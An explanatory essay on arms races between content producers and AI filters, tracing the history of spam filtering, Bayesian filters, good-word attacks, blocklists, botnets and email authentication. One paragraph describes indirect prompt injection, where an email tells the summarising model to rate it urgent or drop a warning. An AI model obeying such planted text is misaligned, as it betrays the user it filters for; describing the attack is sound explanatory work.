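# Arms races when AI assistants filter what their users see online

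## What it means for an AI assistant to filter what you see

An AI filter is a language model that decides, on a user's behalf, what online material to show, hide, summarise or recommend. Language models are the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and companies have been building them into mail programs, social networks, browsers and shopping tools. A producer is anyone who publishes or sends material and wants the user to see it, from a newspaper to a spammer. If a filter blocks a producer's material, the producer has a reason to revise the material until it gets through, and the filter's maker then has a reason to change the filter. This contest over AI filters is only a few years old, but spammers and mail providers have been through a similar one, as have advertisers and the makers of ad blockers.

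### One day, three filters

Suppose an office worker in Chicago opens Gmail's AI Inbox one morning in November 2026. Google's Gemini model lists suggested to-dos, such as a bill due tomorrow or a form to sign, and below them short summaries of topics to catch up on. According to Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, this view draws only on the "Primary" tab. It excludes mail that Gmail has put under Promotions or Social, spam, and anything she has archived, muted or snoozed. It also doesn't handle attachments or encrypted mail. The model picks out whatever looks important from the rest. She can still find the messages it passed over in her ordinary inbox. Google describes buttons for rating or removing an item that appears, but none for listing the items left out.

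Next she opens a thread of thirty replies and reads the summary at the top. A colleague objected to the plan in the nineteenth reply. The summary may leave out the objection, and she would have to read the thread to find out.

At lunch she scrolls through X, formerly Twitter, using Bouncer, a browser extension (a small program added to a browser) from the AI company Imbue. Bouncer hides posts that match a phrase in ordinary English. She has typed "pessimism", which hides the gloomy forecasts she had in mind but also a friend's post about losing a job. This time she can check what was removed. According to Imbue's *Bouncer* listing in the Chrome Web Store, the extension keeps every post it has removed, with a justification, and she can restore any of them with a click. The log cannot include posts that X's own ranking never sent to her browser.

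In the evening she asks a chat assistant which dehumidifier to buy for a damp basement. The assistant works as a search agent, a language model that searches the web, reads the results and then answers a question or recommends something. It runs a few searches, opens some of the pages and recommends three machines. She sees those three, perhaps with links to its sources, but not the machines it rejected, the results it never opened, or the bad review it read and gave little weight.

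### Four jobs and four places

Her day included four kinds of filtering. Blocking removes an item outright, as Bouncer did with the friend's post. Ranking keeps every item and puts them in order, though the four-hundredth post on a long feed is effectively hidden. Summarizing keeps the item but drops most of its words. Recommending leaves out everything the assistant doesn't choose. This matters a lot to producers, because a message can get past a blocker just by looking unobjectionable, but a dehumidifier has to beat all the other dehumidifiers to be recommended.

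One product can do several of these jobs at once. In January 2026, Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced AI Inbox, promising a view that "filters out the clutter" and moves high-stakes items to the top. To rank the mail, Gemini identifies a user's "VIPs" from the people the user writes to often, the contacts list, and relationships it infers from the messages.

A filter can also run in different places, and where it runs determines what information it can use. A mail provider or social platform handles material for all its users, so it can compare one message with millions of others before anybody opens it. A browser handles the pages that one person visits. An extension works inside the browser, with the permissions the browser maker grants, and usually gets to a post only after the platform has chosen and delivered it. The assistant in the dehumidifier example fetches the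 material itself, and the user may never open the original. A different company controls the filter in each place, which raises the separate question of who decides what the assistant lets through.

Gmail, which had 3 billion users according to Google's January announcement, is the largest example in use in late 2026. Thread summaries went to consumer accounts first, and on 10 November Google (2026) began extending them to all users aged 18 or older of Workspace, its paid suite for organisations. The summaries are on by default, so many people will have a summarising filter they never asked for, though a user or an administrator can switch it off. AI Inbox is less widely available. Mehta (2026), in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*, reported in October that it was coming to Workspace accounts, but only for English-speaking users in the United States.

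Meta's feed controls also sit on the platform, but they start from something the user says. Users of Threads, Meta's short-post network, can steer their feed by publishing a post that begins "Dear Algo" and names what they want more or less of (Meta, *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026). The request changes their feed for three days, and other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. Facebook followed in October. Its users can add or remove topics from a list of interests the platform has inferred, or type their wishes into a chatbot prompt (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). Topics that users add get extra weight only for a limited period (Hutchinson, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, 2026).

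The Facebook feature is a borderline case of an AI filter. Its language model helps interpret the user's request, and the platform combines the result with older signals such as what the user watches and clicks. Users can roughly check what the ranking does by comparing the ranked feed with a plain feed of posts from followed accounts, newest first, which Meta's *User Control* page also lists.

Bouncer is a much smaller product, and it belongs to neither the platform nor the browser maker. According to Imbue's *Bouncer* (2026) announcement, it sorts posts with Qwen 3.5 4B, a free and fairly small model that Imbue chose because it can follow context and still keep pace with a scrolling user. Imbue's *Bouncer* code repository offers a choice of models, some of which run on the user's own machine and others on cloud services from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Bouncer may therefore hide different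 posts from two people who set the same rule. Imbue also expects X's ranking system to register that the user no longer looks at certain kinds of post and to show fewer of them. That is plausible, but the announcement gives no figures for it.

### Two kinds of error

A filter can let through something the user did not want. It can also remove something the user did want, which is a false positive. Suppose 200 emails and posts reach a user in a day, and 60 of them are unwanted. The filter catches 95% of those 60 and wrongly removes 1% of the other 140.

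- Unwanted items that get through: 60 × 0.05 = 3
- Wanted items lost: 140 × 0.01 = 1.4

The user ends up with about 142 items, of which 3 are a nuisance. The inbox looks clean, but over a year the filter removes about 511 things that the user wanted.

The user will notice the 3 junk items that get through each day but has little reason to notice the 1.4 wanted items that are lost, so most complaints to the filter's maker will be about junk. A maker who acts on them will tighten the filter. If the tighter version catches 99% of the unwanted items and wrongly removes 4% of the rest, the junk falls from 3 items a day to 0.6, and the losses rise from 1.4 to 5.6. Most users would probably consider this an improvement.

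The share of removals that are mistakes also depends on how much junk there was to begin with. In the first example, the filter removes 58.4 items a day, and about one in 42 of those is a mistake. On a day with only 10 unwanted items among the 200, the same filter removes 9.5 of them along with 1.9 of the 190 wanted ones, so one removal in six is a mistake. A log like Bouncer's lets the user find these mistakes, but in the first example they would have to look through 58 removed items to find one or two, which is much of the work the filter was meant to save.

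Filtering errors are harder to count in real cases. The reviewer in Android Authority's *I thought I’d hate Gmail’s new AI Inbox, but it’s surprisingly great* (2026) used the feature for a few weeks and judged that it "probably filters out too much". Sometimes the reviewer and a partner received the same emails and AI Inbox highlighted them for only one of the two. That could be inconsistency, or the feature could be working as Google intends, since the ranking depends on whom each person writes to. Nobody can count false positives without knowing what each user wanted, and users don't always know this themselves until they have missed something. The arithmetic also treats every item as either shown or hidden, which suits blocking but misses losses like the colleague's objection in the nineteenth reply, where the thread got through without the part that mattered.

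### What makes it an arms race

Error rates like these hold only for the kind of material they were measured on. Software that removes hiss from old recordings can keep its error rate for decades because hiss does not adapt, whereas producers adapt to filters. An arms race arises when each side observes the other and changes in response, and every change uses resources.

Observation is often easy for both sides. A spammer can open an account with a mail provider, send messages to it and see which ones arrive. Marketers count how many people open a message and how many click. Filter makers learn from the messages that users report and the items they restore. Some of the new products give producers more information than the old ones did. A Dear Algo request, for example, is a public post, so anyone can read what its author wants to see less of. But email summaries may give producers less information.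 emailexpert's *Gmail Launches AI Inbox and Gemini-Powered Features*, written for marketers, warns that people will read summaries of more messages without opening them, which will make the share of messages opened, already a poor measure, less reliable.

A seller who disguises a product's name to fool a filter also makes the advertisement harder for buyers to read. If the share of a sender's messages that get through falls from 5% to 1%, the sender must send five times as many to reach the same number of people. The extra messages may cost almost nothing by email, but they can end the business if each one takes human work. The filter's maker pays for computing and risks catching the wrong people whenever it tightens a rule. The race slows down, even if neither side has won, when the next change costs more than it is likely to bring in.

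Evasion means changing material, or how it is delivered, so that a filter lets it through. Some producers do this to deceive. A phisher who poses as a bank to collect passwords has to fool both the filter and the reader. Others only optimise their material, and they adapt quickly. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a vendor's guide for brands, appeared one day after Facebook announced its new controls. It mainly advises brands to make the topic of each post clearer, and it discourages them from hunting for algorithm tricks. Clearer posts do readers no harm. But the same motive can lead a company to pad a page with whatever it thinks will get it past the filter, and there is no sharp line between clarifying and padding.

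Filters also catch some honest producers by mistake. The friend who lost a job was not trying to get past any filter. Neither was the Android Authority reviewer's apartment complex, which sent a warning about unauthorised parking under the subject line "A new post has been added to the wall". AI Inbox found the warning in the body of the message, but a filter that went by subject lines would probably have thrown it out. Honest producers tend to be the worst placed in an arms race, because they often don't know that a filter has stopped them and have nobody on staff to find out. To a filter, a small charity that rewords its newsletter after a drop in donations can look much like a spammer trying a new phrasing.

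### Why spam and ad blocking are the precedents

Like AI filters, spam filters and ad blockers are software that acts for the user, and that content producers do not control but have a financial reason to get past. Both contests have run for more than two decades, long enough to show what each side did after its first idea stopped working. Spam filters mostly run at the mail provider and work against senders the user never wanted to hear from. Ad blockers mostly run in the browser, often against a website the user likes and chose to visit, so it is much less clear who is in the right.

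AI filters differ from spam filters and ad blockers in two ways. First, they filter by meaning. Early spam filters matched words, and ad blockers matched web addresses and page code, so a producer could often evade them by changing the spelling or the address without changing the message. A rule against "arrogance" doesn't list words to avoid, so a writer can get past it only by changing what the post conveys, or at least how the model interprets it.

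The other difference favours the producer, who can try to give the model instructions. Spammers could fool a filter that counted words, but they couldn't instruct it. A language model receives both the user's instructions and the material it is to judge as text, and it does not reliably keep them apart. An email can therefore contain a sentence telling the model to rate the message as urgent or to leave a warning out of the summary, and sometimes the model complies. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

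## 1994–2005: Spam filters learn to read and spammers change their wording

The first known spam email went out in 1978, when Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, advertised a presentation to users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The Internet Society's *The History of Spam* (2014) lists only pranks, a chain letter and a software bug over the next fifteen years. In April 1994, two Phoenix lawyers, Canter and Siegel, hired a programmer to post their advertisement about a green card lottery to every discussion group on Usenet, several thousand in all. According to Templeton's *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse*, other people then used mailing-list software to send junk email to addresses they harvested from Usenet posts.

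Early spam filters relied on hand-written rules. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing such rules and found it easy at first. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) reported that a single rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and 1.2% of his other mail. The last few per cent of spam was hard to catch, and he got more false positives as he tightened the rules.

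SpamAssassin, a popular free filter, assigned points to each of many rules and rejected any message whose total passed a threshold. Spammers could download it too. By January 2003, a company called Assurance Systems offered to run customers' mail through SpamAssassin and tell them whether it would get through, according to Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003).

### How a Bayesian filter scores a message

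Graham proposed letting a program find the clues instead. He argued that spammers could get round any other barrier, but that they always had to deliver their message, so they would have no way past software that could recognise it.

Graham's method is named after Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability as evidence comes in. Two groups had presented Bayesian spam filters in 1998, and the more effective filter caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. Graham's caught 99.5% with under 0.03% false positives. He attributed the difference partly to his larger supply of training mail and partly to his use of the headers, the technical lines that record a message's sender and route.

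The filter starts from two piles of the user's own mail, one of spam and one of wanted messages. Graham had about 4,000 of each. The program splits every message into tokens, which are words or word-like strings, and counts how often each token occurs in each pile. From the counts it works out a spam probability for the token:

p = (b / B) / (b / B + 2g / G)

Here b is the token's count in a spam pile of B messages, and g is its count in a wanted pile of G messages. The 2 is a deliberate bias that protects against false positives by counting every use of a word in wanted mail twice. In a follow-up that December, Graham (2002) gave an example without the doubling. If "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spams and 3 of 500 wanted messages, its spam probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006), or .971. The doubling would lower it to .943. Graham also kept every probability between .01 and .99, ignored rare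 tokens, and assigned .4 to any token the program had never seen.

When a new message arrives, the program selects the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie farthest from .5 in either direction. These are the most telling ones, whether for guilt or for innocence. It then combines them:

P = product(p) / (product(p) + product(1 − p))

Graham treated a message as spam if P was above .9. The formula multiplies the probabilities as if words occurred independently, which they don't. People call this kind of filter "naive" Bayes because of that assumption, but the filter still worked well.

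Suppose a message has only two telling words, "Viagra" at .9848 and "mortgage" at .9995. Both figures come from Graham's own filter in 2003.

- product(p) = .9848 × .9995 ≈ .9843
- product(1 − p) = .0152 × .0005 = .0000076
- P ≈ .99999

Now the spammer adds innocent words, each with a probability of .05. Each word multiplies the first product by .05 and the second by .95, so it divides the odds that the message is spam by 19. Three of them bring P down to about .95, still over the threshold. A fourth brings it to about .50, and the message gets through.

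Four words are therefore enough for a spammer who knows which ones to use. Graham argued that spammers had no way to know, because a word scores .05 only if it turns up far more often in a particular user's wanted mail than in spam. For Graham one such word was "Lisp", the name of a programming language, which he called "a kind of password" for writing to him. For another user it might be the name of a colleague or a street. A random word like "onion" scores near .5 and is never among the fifteen words used in the calculation. Most spam of the time also had far more than two words that strongly suggested spam. One message that reached Graham while he was writing had over fifteen tokens at .99. Words at .05 are slightly closer to .5 than that, so they would not have entered the calculation.

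Graham printed one spam that had got past his filter. By chance, it mentioned several programming languages and the name Morris, which belonged to a good friend of his. He thought the same spam would probably have been caught if the filter's user had a different job and different friends.

### Bowers expects the filters to fail

Jeremy Bowers, a programmer who had built Bayesian filters himself, agreed that they would catch more than 90% of current spam, but he still expected them to fail. In *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, a blog post from November 2002, he wrote that it was a mistake to think only about the messages, because "we're not fighting spam, we're fighting spammers". A spammer could train a filter at home on millions of freely available emails, then reword a message until it passed before sending it.

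Bowers also thought that using several filters would not provide a backup. If three filters catch 90%, 99% and 50% of spam, running all three does not catch 99.95%, because they mostly rely on the same clues. A message written to beat the best of them would probably beat the others.

Bowers expected this defeat to be worse for users than the earlier ones. Spammers had beaten keyword rules by scrambling their words, which made spam easier for a person to spot. To beat a Bayesian filter, a message would have to contain nothing obviously wrong. He imagined a short, polite reply about "the proposal", with a link to some useful information. Recipients would no longer be able to delete junk by glancing at subject lines, and would have to open and read each message. If they then marked it as spam, the filter would begin to count ordinary phrases such as "I think you should consider" against legitimate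 mail.

Bowers gave his forecast a deadline so that others could check it. He predicted that Bayesian filters would stop working less than a year after wide deployment, and that the improved spam would by then have done significant damage to everyone's inbox. The only remedies he saw were charging money to send email and networks of people who vouch for one another.

Several people replied that he had overlooked Graham's point about personal filters. Tsai (2002), in *Spam Filtering's Last Stand?*, wrote that the current version of SpamSieve was over 98% accurate on his spam. Of his last hundred thousand spams, only about two had been so well disguised that he had to read them to be sure. But those spams were sent when few spammers had any reason to write messages that would get past such filters, so they are weak evidence of what would happen once spammers did.

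Bowers, in *Spam Filtering's Last Stand, Part Two*, answered that a user's private vocabulary helps a filter recognise wanted mail much more than it helps it catch spam. All English speakers share a large core of ordinary words that no filter can treat as signs of spam, so a pitch written in those words gives a personal filter almost no evidence. Bowers guessed that at least 80% to 90% of messages written to beat a general filter would pass any given personal one. He also sketched a program that would steer a spammer towards innocent phrasing, and thought he could write it in about three weeks. A user could catch such messages by making the filter more sensitive, but this would produce more false positives.

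Graham and Bowers expected almost the same message, a bland line or two with a link, but they disagreed about how people would respond to it. Graham thought such a weak pitch would draw too few replies to be worth sending, and the blogger Cadenhead made the same point to Bowers. Bowers replied that the tiny fraction of people who answer spam might answer anything. He gave the example of his great-aunt, who in her old age had given money to both major political parties because each warned her about the other. He said this was only a theory and he didn't know whether he believed it.

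### What spammers tried

By the following summer, spammers had started wording their messages to get past Bayesian filters. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, described their tricks and reported that he was still catching over 99.7% of his spam.

Misspelling a word made spam easier to detect. In Graham's filter, "Viagra" scored .9848 and "V1agra" scored .9998. People who wrote to Graham about spam often mentioned the drug, but honest correspondents had no reason to put a digit in its name. A misspelling could work only for a spammer who was nearly the first to use it. Breaking up a word with spaces failed for the same reason. A lone S in the subject line, for example, scored .9427.

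Other spammers put the whole pitch into a picture, leaving none of its words for the filter to count. But the message still needed the code that displays a picture and the web address where the picture was stored, and both scored very high as signs of spam. Programs that wrote out the pitch when the reader opened the message were no better at evading the filter, since hardly any of the mail Graham wanted contained programs.

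Padding spam with extra text neither helped nor hurt it much. Most random dictionary words had never appeared in Graham's mail, so they counted for almost nothing. Passages from books and news articles resembled neither spam nor his usual mail. Invented sender names such as Krystal and Louella helped the filter, because Graham heard from many real strangers but none had yet had those names.

Most of the 0.3% of spam that got past Graham's filter consisted of a little plain text and a web address. He found this encouraging, because readers now had to click to see the pitch, and every extra step loses some of them. He suggested that filters could fetch the linked page and score that too, or check its address against a shared list of sites advertised in spam.

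Graham thought that only one strategy was likely to succeed, rewriting the message in innocent language, and that it would take a lot of work. Someone selling mortgages would have to avoid "refinance" (.9612), "lenders" (.9862) and "mortgage" itself (.9995), and find euphemisms that earlier mortgage spammers hadn't already used. Spamming software could insert words or misspell them, but it couldn't rephrase a pitch. "It would take AI to do that," Graham wrote. He was right, and rewriting didn't become cheap until language models could do it about two decades later.

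Graham was describing one man's mailbox, but controlled tests mostly supported what he said about random words. In 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the POPFile filter, added random words to a short spam and found that only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. But he then gave the attacker feedback through a remote image that loaded when a message reached the reader. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam past that user's filter. Graham-Cumming (2006) pointed out in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that blocking remote images was enough to stop this attack.

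His review also covers a less reassuring test from 2004, in which Wittel and Wu got spam past one filter, SpamBayes, by adding just 50 common English words. The same method failed against another filter, CRM114. Critics objected that the test messages had very little header information, which real filters use heavily.

### Filtering as a game

Machine learning usually assumes that the data don't depend on the classifier. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) and treated spam filtering as a game between two players. The adversary loses utility with each change it makes to a message and gains utility if the message gets through. It looks for the changes that will get the message through with the smallest loss, and leaves the message alone if that loss would exceed the gain.

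This search is fairly easy against naive Bayes, because taking the logarithm of the odds turns the filter's multiplication into addition. In the earlier example, "Viagra" and "mortgage" put the log odds of spam at about 11.8. Graham's threshold of .9 corresponds to 2.2, so the spammer has to lower the log odds by 9.6. Each innocent word with a spam probability of .05 lowers them by 2.9, so three are not quite enough. A spammer who wants to add as few words as possible picks the most innocent ones available until the log odds fall below the threshold.

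The filter's best response is to calculate, for each message that looks innocent, which spams the adversary would have changed into exactly that text and how common those spams are. If they are common enough, the filter blocks the message.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both strategies on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spams. Once the adversary could add up to twenty words to each one, it missed all 481. The filter that took the adversary into account missed 93, and it made no false positives, compared with 2 for the ordinary filter. A spammer who can disguise a message seldom sends it undisguised, so a legitimate email that resembles raw spam becomes less suspicious. Synonyms were harder for the improved filter, which missed 164 spams when the adversary replaced words instead of adding them. The ordinary filter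 missed 408.

These results assume that the adversary knows every probability in the filter and that the filter's design accounts for exactly how hard each change is for the adversary. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Still, one result closely resembles what later happened with real spam. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding game for many rounds, it never settled. The adversary added the words the filter rated most innocent until the filter came to associate them with spam, then dropped them. After a round of disuse, the filter rated them innocent again, and its performance swung back and forth between two levels.

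### Why a shared filter is easier to probe

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a 2005 study by Lowd and Meek, measured how much a spammer could find out about a filter without seeing inside it. The study used mail from Hotmail, Microsoft's free email service, which volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate. Each volunteer had labelled too few messages to train a personal filter, so Lowd and Meek used 500,000 messages to build filters that served everyone, and tested them on 10,000 later messages sent to other users. They built a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. Both add up a weight for each word, but the maximum entropy filter's weights are set to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. It missed 31% fewer spam messages than the naive Bayes filter when nobody was attacking it.

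A good-word attack adds words that the filter associates with legitimate mail. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, partly because many spam messages already contained them. An attacker with no access to the filter did much better by choosing words that were common in public collections of ordinary English but rare in a public archive of spam.

An attacker who could send test messages did better still. In this method, the attacker takes one message that the filter passes and one that it blocks, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word, so both are very close to the filter's threshold. The attacker then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the blocked version. Any word that gets the message through is a good word. A longer procedure finds the strongest good words by testing them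 in combination with bad ones.

The table gives the number of added words that got half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public word counts, no testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

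The filter that was more accurate on ordinary mail was much easier to beat by testing, because it relied heavily on a few words. Both filters were set to wrongly block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate, though some of those "errors" were the volunteers' labelling mistakes. A stricter limit of 5% left the filters more vulnerable.

Whether a few thousand test messages are too many depends on how many people use the filter. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 acceptable for getting ten million emails through, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. A spammer who needed 4,262 tests to get past a filter shared by ten million people would send one test for every 2,346 recipients. If each recipient had a personal filter, the spammer would need thousands of tests for each one.

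Graham argued in January 2003 that if everyone's filter were different, spammers could no longer adjust a message by testing it on their own copy of the filter, and would have to do a test mailing for every change. Spammers did probe the big shared filters. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) reported that spammers opened Hotmail accounts and kept sending test messages until they understood how to beat the filter.

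The attack that needed no testing is better evidence for Bowers's argument, since his imagined spammer also worked from public text. But Lowd and Meek had no personal filters to try it on, so they couldn't check his guess of 80% to 90%.

Sharing a filter had drawbacks even without an attacker. Drawing on work with SpamBayes, Peters (2003) wrote in the mailing-list post *OT* that one classifier for a diverse group was much less effective than one for a single user or a focused list. But to train a personal filter, its owner must sort mail into spam and legitimate mail, which many people won't do. Graham himself urged AOL and Microsoft to give every user an initial filter built from all their users' mail, because he expected the few people who answer spam to be the last to train their own.

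A shared filter is also quicker to repair. In Lowd and Meek's experiment, adding the first good words found by testing to spam made naive Bayes block 63% less of it and maximum entropy 99.8% less. They then retrained both filters with 5,000 extra messages in which the spam contained the attackers' words. When attacked again, each filter blocked almost exactly as much spam as it had before the first attack. Retraining works only if the provider collects new examples faster than spammers find new words. By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message, which no individual could match.

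### How the two predictions fared

AOL had released Bayesian filters to its subscribers by the summer of 2003, so Bowers's year can be counted from then. For *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam ran all the email that one person received from August 2003 to March 2004, 49,086 messages, through several filters in the original order. After each message, they told the filter whether it was spam. SpamAssassin's fixed rules, used alone, missed 7.7% of the spam at the start and 11.4% at the end, so the spam was getting harder to catch. The filters that learned showed no decline. SpamAssassin's rules and learning component together missed 1.5% of the spam and wrongly marked 6 of 9,038 wanted messages as spam.

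The test covered a single mailbox for less than a year, and no real user corrects every mistake immediately. But it showed no collapse on the scale that Bowers predicted, which should have been visible by then. Three years later, *The War Against Spam* (Taylor and Fingal, 2007), an account of Google's own filtering, called the fight against spam a success story of machine learning. Goodman and colleagues, two of whom had worked on Microsoft's filters, also judged that spam had become a stable annoyance for most users.

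Bowers was much more accurate about how spammers would behave. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail disguised its letters with a certain kind of web code. The trick was easy to detect, and it disappeared within a year once filters began detecting it. Over the same period, a way of splitting words that was harder to detect grew from 7% of spam to 15%. Goodman and colleagues also described filtering techniques that had worked well on years of old mail, but spammers adapted within a week after Hotmail deployed them. Bowers underestimated how well a filter could keep up if somebody kept retraining it.

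Bowers's worry about false positives also had some basis. In *Bayesian Experiences*, he described trying the filter in the Mozilla mail program. It was right more than 97% of the time, but it threw out the renewal notice for his web domain and an order confirmation he was waiting for. An attacker could also cause such losses on purpose. In experiments published in 2008, Nelson showed that someone who controlled 1% of the training mail for the SpamBayes filter could make it unusable by filling those messages with ordinary words. In a later post, *Bayesian Filters*, Bowers said he had nothing against the filters themselves, only against the idea that they would solve spam permanently. He was right that they wouldn't, but his original forecast had claimed much more.

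Graham was right that software could recognise spam by its content and that spammers would find that content hard to disguise. He was wrong to doubt filters that run at the provider, as Hotmail's and Google's did. His view on pictures no longer held by 2007 either. Spammers were by then varying each picture at random and surrounding it with harmless text, and these messages were among the hardest to catch.

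Graham's biggest mistake was predicting that if filters became good enough, "the spammers will actually stop sending it." Filters did become good enough for most users, but according to the Internet Society's timeline, spam overtook legitimate email for the first time in 2003 and reached an estimated 88% of all email by 2010. Spammers could afford to have nearly all of their messages blocked because they were sending them from other people's computers.

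## 1998–2024: Blocklists, botnets and the concentration of email

However often a spammer rewords a message, some computer still has to deliver it. Every computer on the internet has an IP address, a number that other machines use to reply to it, and a mail server gets the sending computer's address before it receives any of the message. The address is hard to fake because the two machines have to exchange several replies before any mail is sent. So while Graham and others were training filters on the text of messages, other people were collecting the addresses that spam came from.

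### Lists of bad addresses

A blocklist is a shared list of mail servers or domains whose messages other servers refuse. Spamhaus, which became the best-known publisher of such lists, started in 1998. A mail server that uses a blocklist checks the address of each computer that connects to it and refuses the connection if the address is listed. This takes almost no computing power, since the server never has to store or analyse the message, and one recipient's report can protect everyone who uses the list.

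IP blocklisting was a crude check, but it rejected 80% of the mail reaching Yahoo in 2011, according to *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012). Filters that analyzed message content, such as Bayesian ones, only had to process the remaining fifth.

The first spammers to face blocklists sent their mail through badly configured servers that would forward anyone's mail. Once the lists covered those servers, spammers moved to botnets, networks of ordinary people's computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Each infected computer has its own address, which has no record of spamming until the botnet first uses it.

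In the spring of 2008, computer scientists infiltrated a large botnet called Storm by running eight of the machines that passed on its orders. For about two weeks, they also monitored a blocklist that held 4 to 6 million addresses at any time. Of the 40,864 infected computers that reported their results, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half.

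After a computer's address went on the blocklist, most of the domains the researchers tracked accepted a smaller share of its spam. Many others accepted as much as before, and a large number of small domains seemed to have no effective defence. Storm could also replace the computers it lost. The researchers estimated that its own emails could infect 3,500 to 8,500 new ones a day.

### Borrowing a good name

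A provider can refuse mail from a stranger's home computer without much risk, but refusing mail from Yahoo's servers would cut off millions of legitimate senders. So spammers opened accounts at the big webmail providers and sent from there. The providers responded with CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as distorted letters that people could read but programs mostly could not. Spammers then paid people to solve them.

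Paying workers to solve the puzzles made accounts more expensive, but spammers could still afford them. If workers charge $1 per thousand puzzles and the provider closes each account after 100 spam messages, sending a million messages takes 10,000 accounts, and the puzzles cost $10. If the provider closes accounts after ten messages instead, the puzzles cost $100.

Spammers also used their accounts to vote on their own mail. Webmail users can mark a message as "spam" or "not spam", and the provider uses these votes to judge later mail from the same source. A spammer can therefore send messages to accounts they control and mark them all "not spam". Rao and Reiley found that 63% of "not spam" votes came from accounts that had never voted "spam". Some of these accounts probably belonged to real people who had only ever recovered a legitimate message from the spam folder, so 63% is not the share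 of votes that were fake. But most people have far more reason to report spam than to recover legitimate mail, so honest users seem unlikely to account for so large a share.

### One message through the checks

A blocklist only records whether a sender is blocked. Sender reputation is a score based on a sender's past behaviour, which a provider uses instead of reading the message. The score can reflect complaints and sudden jumps in volume, but it has to be tied to an identifiable sender. IP addresses are a poor way to identify senders because they change hands and many senders can share one. The name in a message's "From" line used to be no proof of who sent it, because the original email system let any sender write any name there. Three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, now let a provider check that name.

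Suppose a museum hires a mailing company to send its newsletter, and one copy goes to a Gmail user. When the company's server connects to Gmail's, Gmail sees the server's IP address. Gmail looks up that address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory, to find the server's name, then looks up the name to check that it leads back to the same address. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require this match and an encrypted connection from every sender. They also warn that mail from an IP address on a blocklist is more likely to be marked as spam.

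The next check is SPF (Sender Policy Framework). The museum has published a list in DNS of the servers that may send its mail, and Gmail checks whether the mailing company's server is on it. If the museum forgot to add the company, the check fails even though the newsletter is genuine. SPF checks the return address for undeliverable mail, which readers normally never see, so a phisher could use their own domain there, pass SPF, and still write the museum's name in the "From" line.

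With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the mailing company signs the newsletter with a secret key, and the museum publishes the matching public key in DNS. Gmail uses the public key to check that the signer had the secret key and that nobody changed the signed parts on the way. This doesn't stop the phisher either, because they can sign the fake newsletter with a key for their own domain.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) closes the gap by requiring the domain in the "From" line to match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The museum's newsletter passes. The phisher's message passes SPF and DKIM for the phisher's own domain but fails DMARC because its "From" line names the museum. The museum can ask other servers to deliver messages that fail, put them in the spam folder or refuse them. The IETF's standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting,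 and Conformance (DMARC)*, treats this request as only the domain owner's preference, and the receiving provider makes the final decision.

Gmail now has good evidence that the newsletter came from the museum, so it can use the museum's record as a sender. If earlier recipients often reported the museum's mail, this copy is more likely to go to spam. Gmail's filters can still mark it as spam because of its content. If it reaches the inbox and the reader clicks "spam", the click counts against the next newsletter.

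A spammer can register a new domain, set up all three standards and pass every check, so passing doesn't show that anyone wants the message. But a new domain has no good record, and Google tells senders to start with a low volume and increase it slowly, because a sudden jump can lead to limits or a worse reputation. The spammer has to spend time building a domain's reputation and loses that work once people start complaining.

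### What a million spams earned

How much each of these obstacles matters depends on how much a spammer earns per message, which the researchers inside Storm measured. They changed the links in some of the botnet's spam for an online pharmacy to point to a copy of the pharmacy's website that they ran themselves. Visitors could fill a shopping cart but got an error message when they tried to pay. The researchers counted each attempt to pay as a sale.

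Over 26 days, the botnet sent 347.6 million of these messages. They brought 10,522 visitors to the site, and 28 of them tried to buy something. All but one wanted a "male-enhancement" product, and the orders came to $2,731.88, according to the study, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Economics of Spam* (2008).

- Revenue per million messages: $2,731.88 / 347.6 = $7.86
- Average order: $2,731.88 / 28 = $97.57
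- Orders needed to pay $20 per million: 347.6 × 20 / 97.57 ≈ 72
- Orders needed to pay $50 per million: 347.6 × 50 / 97.57 ≈ 179

The market price for sending spam was about $20 to $50 per million messages, and the researchers used a figure of just under $80. Anyone who had hired Storm at those prices to advertise this pharmacy would have lost money. They would probably have lost even more than a comparison with total sales implies, since the pharmacy programme likely kept about half of each sale.

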